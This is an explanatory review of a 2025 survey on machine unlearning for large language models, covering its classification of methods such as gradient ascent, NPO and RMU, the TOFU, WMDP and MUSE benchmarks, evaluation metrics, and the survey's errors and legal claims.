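# Geng et al.'s 2025 Survey of Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models

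## The survey and the problem it covers

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained AI model without fully retraining it. LLM unlearning applies this to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It means changing a trained model, or its input and output text, so that it loses the chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies the methods for doing this and the tests of whether they work. The same team soon revised it under the title *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025).

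### Why a model might need to forget

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Some passages affect the weights so strongly that the finished model can repeat them, even though it stores no separate copy of the text. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025) name sensitive and copyrighted content as the two concerns. A chatbot might give a stranger a private person's home address, or reproduce long stretches of a novel whose author never agreed to its use.

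Hazardous knowledge is a harder case because the text to remove is harder to identify than, say, a leaked address. A model can pick up facts useful for making a biological weapon from textbooks and papers that are neither private nor pirated, so someone first has to decide where ordinary biology stops and the hazard begins. Li and colleagues include removing such knowledge among the uses of unlearning, along with removing discriminatory language and the stereotypes a model may absorb from it.

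The obvious remedy is to remove the unwanted text from the training data and retrain, but Li and colleagues call the cost prohibitive for models of this size, and Yuan and colleagues start from the same premise. Neither gives a figure, though the argument hardly needs one because deletion requests keep coming. A developer who retrained in January to honour one request would need another full training run in February for the next. Removing a document from the finished model is harder than deleting a database row, which is stored in one place, because the document slightly changed a great many weights, as did millions of other documents.

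### What counts as forgetting

Researchers divide the data into a *forget set*, the data or knowledge they want to remove, and a *retain set*, the data on which the model's performance should stay the same. Ideally, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from the *retain-only model*, which is trained from scratch on everything except the forget set.

A model trained only on the retain set, which is the ideal for unlearning, can still know facts that appear in the forget set. If the forget set contains one news article about a man and the retain set contains another, the model never saw the first article but may still know the man's job. Removing a document's influence is therefore a different aim from erasing a fact, and the survey shifts between the two. Its abstract gives the goal as removing the influence of undesirable data, but much of its discussion concerns knowledge that a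 model could have picked up from many sources.

Another distinction is between *removal*, where the information is no longer in the weights, and *suppression*, where it is still there but the model does not normally output it. Two models asked for the private address may both reply that they do not know it, even if one no longer contains the address and the other has only been trained to decline. A reworded question or a little extra training may recover the address from the second model. Li and colleagues treat the difference between real forgetting and "mere suppression" as critical for evaluation, and researchers still dispute how often any current method achieves real forgetting.

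### The objective

Li and colleagues express the goal of unlearning as one formula:

min over θ of { −L_f(θ) + λL_r(θ) }

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss, L_f, measures the model's prediction error on the forget set, and the retain loss, L_r, measures it on the retain set. Because of the minus sign in front of L_f, the whole expression falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. The second term penalises the model for getting worse at everything else. The number λ, which is zero or larger, sets how much weight the second term gets. At λ = 0 only forgetting counts, so a model that produced gibberish on every subject would score very well. A large λ protects the model's other abilities but may leave much of the unwanted knowledge in place.

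The formula differs from the ideal of the retain-only model because it rewards raising the loss on the forget set without limit. The usual loss for a single word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. A model that has memorised a woman's birthplace might give the right town a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. A retain-only model that had never read about her might spread its guess evenly over a hundred towns, for a loss of about 4.6. Driving the probability down further, to one in ten thousand, raises the loss to 9.2 and still improves the score, but a model that avoids the right town this strongly no longer resembles one that never learned it. Only the retain term limits this effect, which fits the survey's remark that plain gradient ascent, the method of simply raising the error on the forget set, often ruins the quality of a model's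 output.

Both terms of the formula are prediction errors, so a model can also score low by suppressing information without removing it. The formula describes only some of the methods in the survey, since one of the four families works on prompts and answers and leaves θ unchanged.

### Two ways to set up an experiment

Researchers testing an unlearning method need a model that has learned certain information and a way to check whether that information remains after unlearning. The survey distinguishes two such setups, or "paradigms."

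In *fine-tuning-then-unlearning*, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model, or train it a little further, on a small dataset of new facts. They then split the dataset into a forget set and a retain set and try to remove the forget set's facts from the model. TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, works this way. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. Researchers therefore know exactly which text each fact came from, and they can build a retain-only model with one more short fine-tuning run.

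*Direct unlearning* targets knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, the first phase of training, on general text. For example, researchers try to make a model fail WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, while keeping it competent elsewhere. Here Li and colleagues assume that the target knowledge came from many points in the pretraining data. The forget set, drawn from a pretraining corpus or from public sources such as Wikipedia, is then only a sample of a body of knowledge that nobody has fully listed. Building a true retain-only model would require finding every relevant document and repeating the pretraining, and unlearning is meant to avoid that work.

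The setup that allows a clean comparison is therefore the artificial one. A person who asks a company to delete her data, or a government worried about weapons, is usually concerned with what a model learned in pretraining, among millions of other documents. TOFU sets aside at most 400 of its 4,000 newly taught answers for forgetting. Success at removing them is evidence about a method, but weaker evidence about whether it could meet those requests.

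### The legal motive

Li and colleagues also present unlearning as a legal requirement. They write that two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024, mandate a "right to be forgotten" and require mechanisms to delete specific data on request. This is correct for the GDPR, whose Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data, but the AI Act creates no such right. Article 2(7) of the Act, in the July 2026 wording given in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, leaves the GDPR unchanged, subject to two of the Act's own articles. According to *Recital 10* of the Act, people keep their existing rights under data-protection law, and the Act's rules should make those rights easier to exercise.

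The AI Act does contain a narrow duty to delete data. Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) inserted in July 2026, lets developers process especially sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. When the survey appeared, Article 10(5) imposed the same safeguards on developers of high-risk systems. But this duty concerns data that a developer collected for a bias check, and it applies whether or not anyone requests deletion.

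Even the GDPR right has limits. The Irish Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists cases where it does not apply, among them processing that is necessary for freedom of expression, scientific research or defending a legal claim. The right covers only personal data, so a novelist who wants her book removed from a model, or a regulator worried about what a model can reveal about pathogens, needs another legal ground. Article 17 does not mention trained models, so how far it applies to a model's weights is a matter of interpretation.

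A pending reform would address that last point for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would require a company to remove such data if it finds any in an AI model, according to the passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the company would have to re-engineer the model, it would instead have to keep the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. In unlearning terms, the Commission asked for removal and would accept effective suppression as a fallback. The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

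### The document itself

Five of the survey's nine authors, including Geng and Li, work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. The others come from three German institutions (the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, the Technical University of Munich and the Technical University of Darmstadt) and the University of Toronto.

Geng and colleagues posted the first version on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 22 February 2025 and the second on 31 May 2025. The PDF of the second version has a new title and lists Li first, while the arXiv listing keeps the old title and lists Geng first, so the paper appears in bibliographies under either name. The PDF marks both names with a dagger, which usually means equal contribution. As of August 2025, the arXiv listing named no journal or conference.

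Geng et al. wrote the survey to fill a gap, stating in the abstract that no comprehensive survey had yet organised the field systematically. In the second version, they support this claim with a table of four earlier surveys, one by Si and colleagues, one by Xu, and two by teams with a lead author named Liu.

| Survey | Date given | Has a taxonomy | Types of method | Models covered | Adversarial evaluations |
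|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | December 2023 | Yes | 3 | Text only | 0 |
| Xu | April 2024 | Yes | 3 | Text only | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2024 | No | 6 | Text and multimodal | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2024 | No | 5 | Text and multimodal | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | May 2025 | Yes | 10 | Text and multimodal | 7 |

Multimodal models handle images as well as text, and adversarial evaluations test whether a model has robustly forgotten information or only suppresses it. The claim holds on these columns, since none of the four earlier surveys combines a taxonomy with multimodal coverage. However, Geng et al. chose the columns, and the count of ten depends on how they divided their categories. The last column is more informative, because three of the four earlier surveys listed no adversarial evaluation and so offered readers little help in telling suppression from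 removal. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2025, has since compared 18 benchmarks and sorted the metrics for memorised knowledge into 10 categories.

For future work, Li and colleagues call for a theory that can formally guarantee forgetting, methods for multimodal models, and ways to meet complicated real requests, such as erasing everything a model knows about one person or organisation.

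In the second version, Geng et al. also acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work and that they ran no experiments. So when they rate one method's forgetting as high and another's as low, they are judging other people's results, which come from different models, datasets and tests.

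## How the survey classifies and rates unlearning methods

Geng and colleagues divide unlearning methods into four families, according to what a developer must change or build. Direct fine-tuning trains the model further on data chosen to make it forget. Localized parameter modification changes particular layers, neurons or weights. Auxiliary-model methods train a second model on the unwanted material and use it to correct the original. Input/output-based methods change only the prompts a model receives or the answers it returns. The survey grades each of the ten methods in these families on utility preservation (how well the model keeps its other abilities), robust forgetting and efficiency.

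### Direct fine-tuning

Relabelling is the simplest of the ten. Researchers replace the answers in the forget set with neutral ones and fine-tune the model on the result.

Gradient ascent needs no replacement answers. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, using this loss:

L_GA(θ) = −E[−log p(y | x; θ)] = E[log p(y | x; θ)]

Here x is a prompt from the forget set, y is its answer, p is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and E is the average over the forget set. Minimising L_GA makes the answer less likely. Li and colleagues print the formula correctly but wrongly describe it as "equivalent to minimizing the negative log-likelihood". Gradient ascent maximises the negative log-likelihood, whereas minimising it, as training usually does, would teach the model the forget set again.

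Like the survey's general objective, this loss has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that each step can keep moving the model by a constant amount even after it has stopped giving the unwanted answer. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the invented authors in TOFU, the model came closest to the retain-only model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. Developers can replace the usual retain loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

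Preference optimisation comes from alignment research, where developers train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), as adapted for unlearning, the forget-set answer is the rejected one and a refusal such as "I do not know the answer" is the preferred one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps only the rejected answer:

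L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ_ori)

The ratio r is the answer's probability now, divided by its probability in the original model, θ_ori. The developer chooses β, a positive number. For each answer, the gradient of this loss, which sets the direction and strength of a training step, equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

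In the earlier example, the model gives a woman's birthplace a probability of 0.9. If β is 1, r and the weight both start at 1, so NPO's gradient is the same as gradient ascent's. Once the probability has fallen to 0.009, r is 0.01 and the weight is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, so NPO's gradient is only about 2% of gradient ascent's.

A smaller β weakens this brake. At β = 0.1, the same hundredfold drop leaves a weight of 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. However, r can fall very quickly for a long answer, because the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of 20 tokens becomes ten times less likely, r is 10⁻²⁰ and the weight is back at 0.02 even with β = 0.1.

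For the simplified case of logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO slows the model's drift from its starting point but does not stop it. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The remaining direct method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training favours outputs that score highly. The survey's leading example is Quark, which does not use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, although Li and colleagues say it does. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) sort samples of the model's text into bins by score and put a marker for the bin in front of each sample. They then train the model by ordinary next-word prediction, with a penalty for drifting from the original, and add the top bin's marker whenever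 they want clean text. They credit earlier work with PPO for the idea of the penalty, but their experiments compare Quark with PPO as a rival method. Given 25 attempts at continuing each prompt, the original GPT-2 model produced something toxic at least once for 52% of prompts, compared with 4.4% for a version trained with PPO and 3.5% for one trained with Quark.

The survey describes the bins and markers accurately, so only the algorithm's name is wrong. A bigger problem with the example is that Quark suppresses toxicity, repetition and unwanted sentiment. These are habits of style, and suppressing them is little evidence that a model can lose a fact. DeMem, the other reinforcement-learning method in the survey, is more relevant because it rewards the model for paraphrasing forget-set text instead of repeating it.

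### Localized parameter modification

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Representation engineering changes these activations. Its main example is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which combines two losses:

L_forget = E[(1/L_x) Σ_t ‖H_θ(t) − c·u‖²]

L_retain = E[(1/L_x) Σ_t ‖H_θ(t) − H_ori(t)‖²]

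H_θ(t) stands for the activations of token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and H_ori(t) for those of the original model. L_x is the number of tokens in the text, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. The first loss, computed on the forget set, pushes the activations towards the same meaningless vector for every hazardous passage, so later layers receive noise instead of the hazardous content. The second, computed on the retain set, keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. Adaptive RMU replaces the constant c with a value that scales with the size of the original activations, because a fixed size works poorly in deeper layers.

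Locate-then-unlearn methods first search for the components that hold the unwanted knowledge. DEPN raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in a number of steps, such as 20, and adds up how strongly the probability of the private information responds at each step. WAGLE scores individual weights using both the forget set and the retain set, so that it can avoid weights that other knowledge depends on. Needle looks for vectors that encode a particular concept and disrupts them. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, target the layers where a model looks up a fact instead of the later layers where it extracts the answer. They reason that an attacker may find another way to extract a fact that is still present in the model.

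### Auxiliary models and input/output methods

In contrastive decoding, developers correct the original model's scores as it generates text. The survey's example, ULD, trains an assistant model to predict the forget set well and to give every token equal probability on the retain set. Subtracting the assistant's scores from the original model's lowers mainly the tokens that the forget set made likely. Knowledge distillation trains the model to imitate a "teacher" whose scores already include such a correction. One version, RKLD, lowers the scores of only those tokens whose scores rise when a copy of the model trains on the forget set. With task vectors, developers edit the model's weights directly. They fine-tune a copy on the unwanted material and subtract the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, τ = θ_a − θ_ori, from the original's weights.

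Input/output-based methods don't change the model's weights, so they can only suppress knowledge. A classifier can detect prompts about the forbidden subject and scramble their numerical form before the model processes them. Simpler guardrails either filter the model's answers or instruct it to refuse. In-context unlearning places examples from the forget set in the prompt with their labels flipped. ULD also leaves the weights unchanged and can only suppress knowledge, although the survey groups it with task vectors, which change the weights.

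### The grades

The second version of the survey grades the ten methods as follows.

| Family | Method | Utility preservation | Robust forgetting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Relabelling | Low | Medium | High |
| Direct fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Low | High | High |
| Direct fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | High | Medium | High |
| Direct fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | High | Medium | High |
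| Localized modification | Representation engineering | High | Medium | Medium |
| Localized modification | Locate-then-unlearn | High | High | Medium |
| Auxiliary models | Contrastive decoding | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Auxiliary models | Task vectors | Low | Medium | Low |
| Auxiliary models | Knowledge distillation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Input/output | Input/output-based | High | Low | High |

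Geng et al. give no criteria for "High", "Medium" or "Low" and name no test, threshold or dataset behind any cell. A reader therefore cannot tell whether "High" robust forgetting means that a method withstood attacks or only that its scores on the forget set fell sharply.

Four of the grades also reverse assessments in the first version, from three months earlier. That version listed utility as a problem for preference optimisation and representation engineering, and efficiency as a problem for reinforcement learning and input/output-based methods. The second version rates all four "High" and gives no reason for the changes.

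The efficiency column gives every method in a family the same grade, which is convenient for readers but doubtful as a measurement. RMU gets a lower grade than gradient ascent, yet it computes its loss at one layer and updates only three layers. Reinforcement learning gets "High", although *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu and colleagues, lists slow convergence and unstable training as its widely acknowledged weaknesses. The first version's warning looks better founded on reinforcement learning. The revision is easier to defend on input/output methods because simple guardrails add little overhead, though that overhead recurs on every query.

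### Testing the grades

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest check on the other two columns. It tests twelve methods on one model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, with the biology part of WMDP as the knowledge to remove. It measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy and by whether the model's written answers still imply the correct one. It measures utility with multiple-choice exams and with tasks that require writing, such as following instructions and solving maths problems.

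They also attacked the unlearned models in four ways:

- 100 steps of further training on the forget set itself
- 250 steps of training on unrelated tasks
- rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory
- adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks

The twelve did not include plain gradient ascent, but they did include its close relative GradDiff, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. Fan and colleagues group GradDiff with NPO and its variants because all of them push the model's predictions away from the original model's. Among methods with no special protection against attack, this group generally resisted retraining on the forget set better than RMU or the refusal-based methods, and resisted jailbreaks better than RMU and its relatives. These results give some support to the survey's "High" rating for gradient ascent.

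Fan and colleagues suggest that these models may resist jailbreaks because they have partly lost the ability to write. On a multiple-choice question about RNA viruses, the NPO model picked a wrong option, which would count as successful unlearning. When it had to write the answer, it repeated one meaningless string. Such a model reveals nothing to an attacker, but a retain-only model would have written a fluent sentence, perhaps a wrong one. The group's advantage can also reverse after training on unrelated tasks, where RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice accuracy.

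Zhang and colleagues had already compared the results of gradient ascent with the retain-only model. When they tried to remove 10% of the author profiles in TOFU, none of the gradient-ascent variants they tested came close enough to that model to pass their statistical test for meaningful forgetting. The grade is therefore defensible only if robust forgetting means that the answer is hard to recover.

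The following results for NPO and RMU on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also show what happened to the revised utility grades.

| Method | WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU accuracy (higher is better) | WMDP after 4-bit rounding | MMLU after 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Guessing among WMDP's four options would score 0.25, so by this measure both methods removed knowledge about equally well, but NPO lost 14 more points on MMLU. NPO also scored much lower than RMU on the tasks that require writing. The survey's "High" utility rating fits RMU but not NPO. DPO stayed close to the original model on instruction-following and maths. The survey's single row for preference optimisation therefore covers two methods with opposite results, and the warning in the first version was right about one of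 them.

Results also depend on what the model has to forget. Fan and colleagues repeated the rounding test on the books portion of MUSE, a benchmark that the survey omits. There, NPO's score for remembering the forget set rose from 2.10 to 30.30 after rounding to 4 bits, whereas rounding had made no difference to NPO on WMDP. Rounding damaged the RMU model generally, lowering its score from 24.44 to 8.16 on the forget set and from 59.55 to 25.84 on the retain set, so the lower forget-set score is not evidence of better forgetting.

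The survey rates only locate-then-unlearn "High" on both utility and robust forgetting. The twelve-method study did not test this approach, since it includes neither DEPN nor WAGLE. *SIMU* (2025) briefly reviews such methods, including DEPN, and notes that most of the older experiments used masked language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that few researchers have checked whether the results carry over to models that write text from left to right.

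A more direct test needs a model in which researchers know where the facts are stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built two such models for *LACUNA*, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on invented people's phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and let the data about each group of people change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method altered the weights that held the data. Leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the data. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple gradient-based method erased the data strongly and resisted those attacks.

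This supports the idea behind the "High" grade but weakens the case for the grade itself. Finding the right weights does seem to make forgetting robust, but the methods Boglioni and colleagues tested could not find them. The setup may also make the idea look better than it is, because nothing in normal training confines one person's details to weights reserved for them.

How tangled the unwanted knowledge is with the wanted knowledge also varies between models, which a grade for the method alone doesn't reflect. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and changed only the model. Models that stored the two kinds of knowledge more separately consistently lost less of the wanted knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

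### Another way to sort the methods

Qiu and colleagues object to the classification itself. For example, they argue that classifying RMU as "localized parameter modification" merges two separate decisions, how to change the weights and which weights to change. RMU changes the weights to scramble activations, and its three layers were picked by trial and error. A developer could apply RMU's loss to other layers, or restrict NPO to weights that WAGLE selects. Combining NPO with WAGLE has no natural place in Li and colleagues' classification, which puts the two in different families.

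Qiu and colleagues propose an alternative that sorts methods by when they act: during training, after training, or while the model answers. Within the large after-training group, they treat the loss and the choice of weights as independent questions. Their scheme splits up the auxiliary-model family, placing ULD with the methods that act while the model answers, RKLD with the fine-tuning losses, and task vectors with the composite approaches.

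Sorting by time also includes training-time methods, which none of the survey's four families covers. In the best-known design, SISA, developers split the training data into parts and save copies of the model during training. When a deletion request arrives, they resume training from a copy that was not trained on the data to be deleted. This guarantees that the deleted data has no influence on the new model, which no method in the survey's table can guarantee, but it works only if developers planned for it before training.

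The survey's scheme is most useful for choosing a method when access or resources are limited. A company that can reach a model only through a chat interface can rule out everything except input/output methods. One that has the weights but lacks the resources to train a second model can rule out the auxiliary family. Sorting by time is less helpful for this choice because it groups ULD, which needs an extra trained model and access to the original model's word scores, with a one-line instruction to refuse. Neither scheme separates methods that remove knowledge from those that suppress it. Ren and colleagues come closer to that distinction by dividing methods by intention.

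## Evidence from benchmarks and output scores

Most of the evidence about unlearning comes from a few benchmarks. Each has one set of questions about what a model should forget and another about what it should still know. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's "de facto testbed".

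### What the benchmarks test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created *TOFU* by using GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write questions and answers about them. In an early draft, most of the authors had birth years in the 1970s and most of the book titles contained words such as "echoes" or "whispers", so the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance. An unlearning method must remove what a model has learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

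Maini and colleagues also question the model about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts to see how much unlearning harms its other knowledge. When they used GradDiff to remove ten authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's answers about other invented authors quickly got worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 questions that experts chose to test whether a model has hazardous knowledge without including sensitive details. Its creators warned that using it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used it alone.

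The RWKU benchmark covers 200 famous people. It has 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about related knowledge that the model should keep. Developers receive only each person's name, so they have to generate their own text for unlearning.

The survey also describes four benchmarks for models that handle images, as well as Who's Harry Potter, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 330 questions about the books. Li and colleagues place Who's Harry Potter under fine-tuning-then-unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) instead groups it with WMDP and RWKU as a test on off-the-shelf models. The *OpenUnlearning* grouping fits better, because the aim is to remove what a model learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. The original method does fine-tune a copy of the model on the books, but only to work out which predictions to change.

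### Accuracy, ROUGE and the truth ratio

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, suits multiple-choice tests, but models with the same accuracy can differ greatly when they write their own answers. For written answers, researchers often use ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. TOFU's version finds the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order, then divides its length by the number of words in the reference answer.

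One of TOFU's reference answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." An unlearned model that wrote "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" would get the genre wrong but still score 0.8, because it would match eight of the ten words. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on TOFU's invented authors after training on them, but it had scored 0.36 before, so a model can score well above zero while knowing nothing about them.

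Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to catch a model that no longer gives the exact answer it learned but still favours the truth. They take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format, and compare their probabilities:

R = average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ p(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens, and the exponent stops long answers from scoring low just for being long. Suppose the adjusted scores average 0.1 for the wrong answers and the right answer scores 0.5. The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If unlearning lowers the right answer's score to 0.1, the model no longer scores it higher than the wrong answers, and the ratio rises to 0.1/0.1 = 1.

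Forgetting therefore raises the truth ratio. The second version of the survey prints the formula correctly but wrongly states that a lower ratio indicates better forgetting. A reader who followed this would rank a model that still knows the answer above one that has forgotten it. Lower is better only under a different formula, such as the one Dorna and colleagues use. They divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, which in this example gives 0.83 before forgetting and 0.5 after.

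A very high ratio is also a bad sign. If the probability of the right answer fell to 0.001, the ratio would be 100, far from what a model trained only on the retained data would give.

### Comparing the model with a retain-only model

Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned model and a retain-only model, then compare the two sets of ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, a cumulative curve shows the share of ratios below each value, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

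They call this p-value *forget quality*. A high value means the test detected no difference between the two models. When they compared a retain-only model with one trained on all the authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Li and colleagues write that a lower statistic indicates more successful unlearning, which is true when the comparison is with a retain-only model. But they leave out that model and present the test as a way to analyse how outputs change "before and after unlearning". In a before-and-after comparison, a method that did nothing would get the lowest statistic. They also list the test under adversarial evaluation, although it uses the model's ordinary probabilities and involves no attempt to recover unlearned information.

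Even with the correct comparison, a high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and the test detects differences less easily when there are few questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried on it in January 2024 passed the usual threshold of 0.05, even after ten rounds of training. In June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, which introduced ULD, reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the same set. ULD leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so a method can score almost perfectly while all the knowledge remains in the weights.

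### MUSE

MUSE is a serious omission from both versions of the survey, since Dorna and colleagues count it among the three most cited and used benchmarks, with TOFU and WMDP. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, judge an unlearned model by six criteria:

- It does not repeat the forget set word for word.
- It cannot answer questions about the forget set.
- It gives no sign that it ever trained on the forget set.
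- It keeps its other abilities.
- It copes with large forget sets.
- It copes with repeated deletion requests.

They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then tried eight unlearning methods. For the third criterion, they ran a membership inference attack, which uses the probability the model assigns to a passage to guess whether it was in the training data. Unlearning can fail this test by leaving the probability unusually high, which means the passage was likely in the data, or by making it abnormally low, which means the passage was likely a target of unlearning.

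These are some of the results for the news articles. All columns except privacy leakage are ROUGE scores out of 100.

| Model | Repeating forget-set text | Answering forget-set questions | Privacy leakage (zero is best) | Answering retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain-only | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
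| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

Plain gradient ascent and NPO stopped the model from repeating the articles, but they also destroyed its ability to answer the retain-set questions. The penalty preserved most of that ability but left much of the unwanted knowledge in place and the privacy leakage almost unchanged. Zero is the wrong target score for questions about the forget-set articles, because the retain-only model scored 33.1 on them without ever having seen those articles.

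Lee and colleagues list task vectors among the methods especially effective at removing memorised content, but their results contradict this. Task vectors lowered the score for repeating text only from 58.4 to 57.2 on the news articles and from 99.8 to 99.7 on the books.

For the last two criteria, the researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. Retain-set performance declined as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also declined as they applied four deletion requests in a row.

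### Testing the metrics themselves

To check whether a metric works, researchers need models whose knowledge they already know. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. For each of twelve metrics, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge would score higher than a randomly chosen model without it. This probability would be 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

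ROUGE scored 0.79, so it would misorder about one pair in five. The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95, and the probability of a paraphrased right answer scored lowest, at 0.71. The truth ratio is therefore a good choice for this purpose, as long as researchers interpret its direction correctly.

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether each metric's assessment of an unlearned model still held after 4-bit rounding and after further training on the forget set. In the combined ranking, extraction strength came first with 0.85, and a membership inference attack called MinK++ came last with 0.61. The truth ratio fell to 0.73. Extraction strength, which the survey does not list, measures how little of an answer a researcher must supply before the model completes the rest. If the model can finish a 20-token answer from its first five tokens, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

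All 60 models were versions of one small model, Llama-3.2 1B, and the 30 with the knowledge had not gone through unlearning. The truth ratio's score of 0.95 shows that it can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that lack it, but suppressed knowledge is harder to distinguish from missing knowledge.

The same team ranked eight unlearning methods and found that the order depended heavily on how they combined the scores. GradDiff ranked first for forgetting, scoring 0.97 against the retain-only model's 0.31, but last on the combined score. Its privacy score was only 0.003 because it had pushed the model's behaviour so far from that of a model that never saw the data.

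### Why good scores can mislead

Thaker and colleagues call benchmarks weak measures of progress for two main reasons. Benchmarks keep forget and retain questions separate, so a method can score well by making the model fail whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Fixed sets of questions also reward methods that suit those questions and may not work on others.

To demonstrate the first problem, they replaced one wrong option in each of a set of questions from the MMLU exam with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's unlearning data. A model should still answer these questions correctly after unlearning. The original model's accuracy generally rose with the change, perhaps because the odd option was easy to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, however, the change cut accuracy by 28%, to almost the level of guessing.

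The name of a single virus seems to have been enough to trigger the noise that RMU trains into a model. The survey's "High" utility grade for representation engineering therefore depends on questions that don't mention the unlearned subject.

Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searched for the names of the authors to be forgotten and blocked any match. Without changing the model, the filter correctly handled at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget questions and all of its retain questions.

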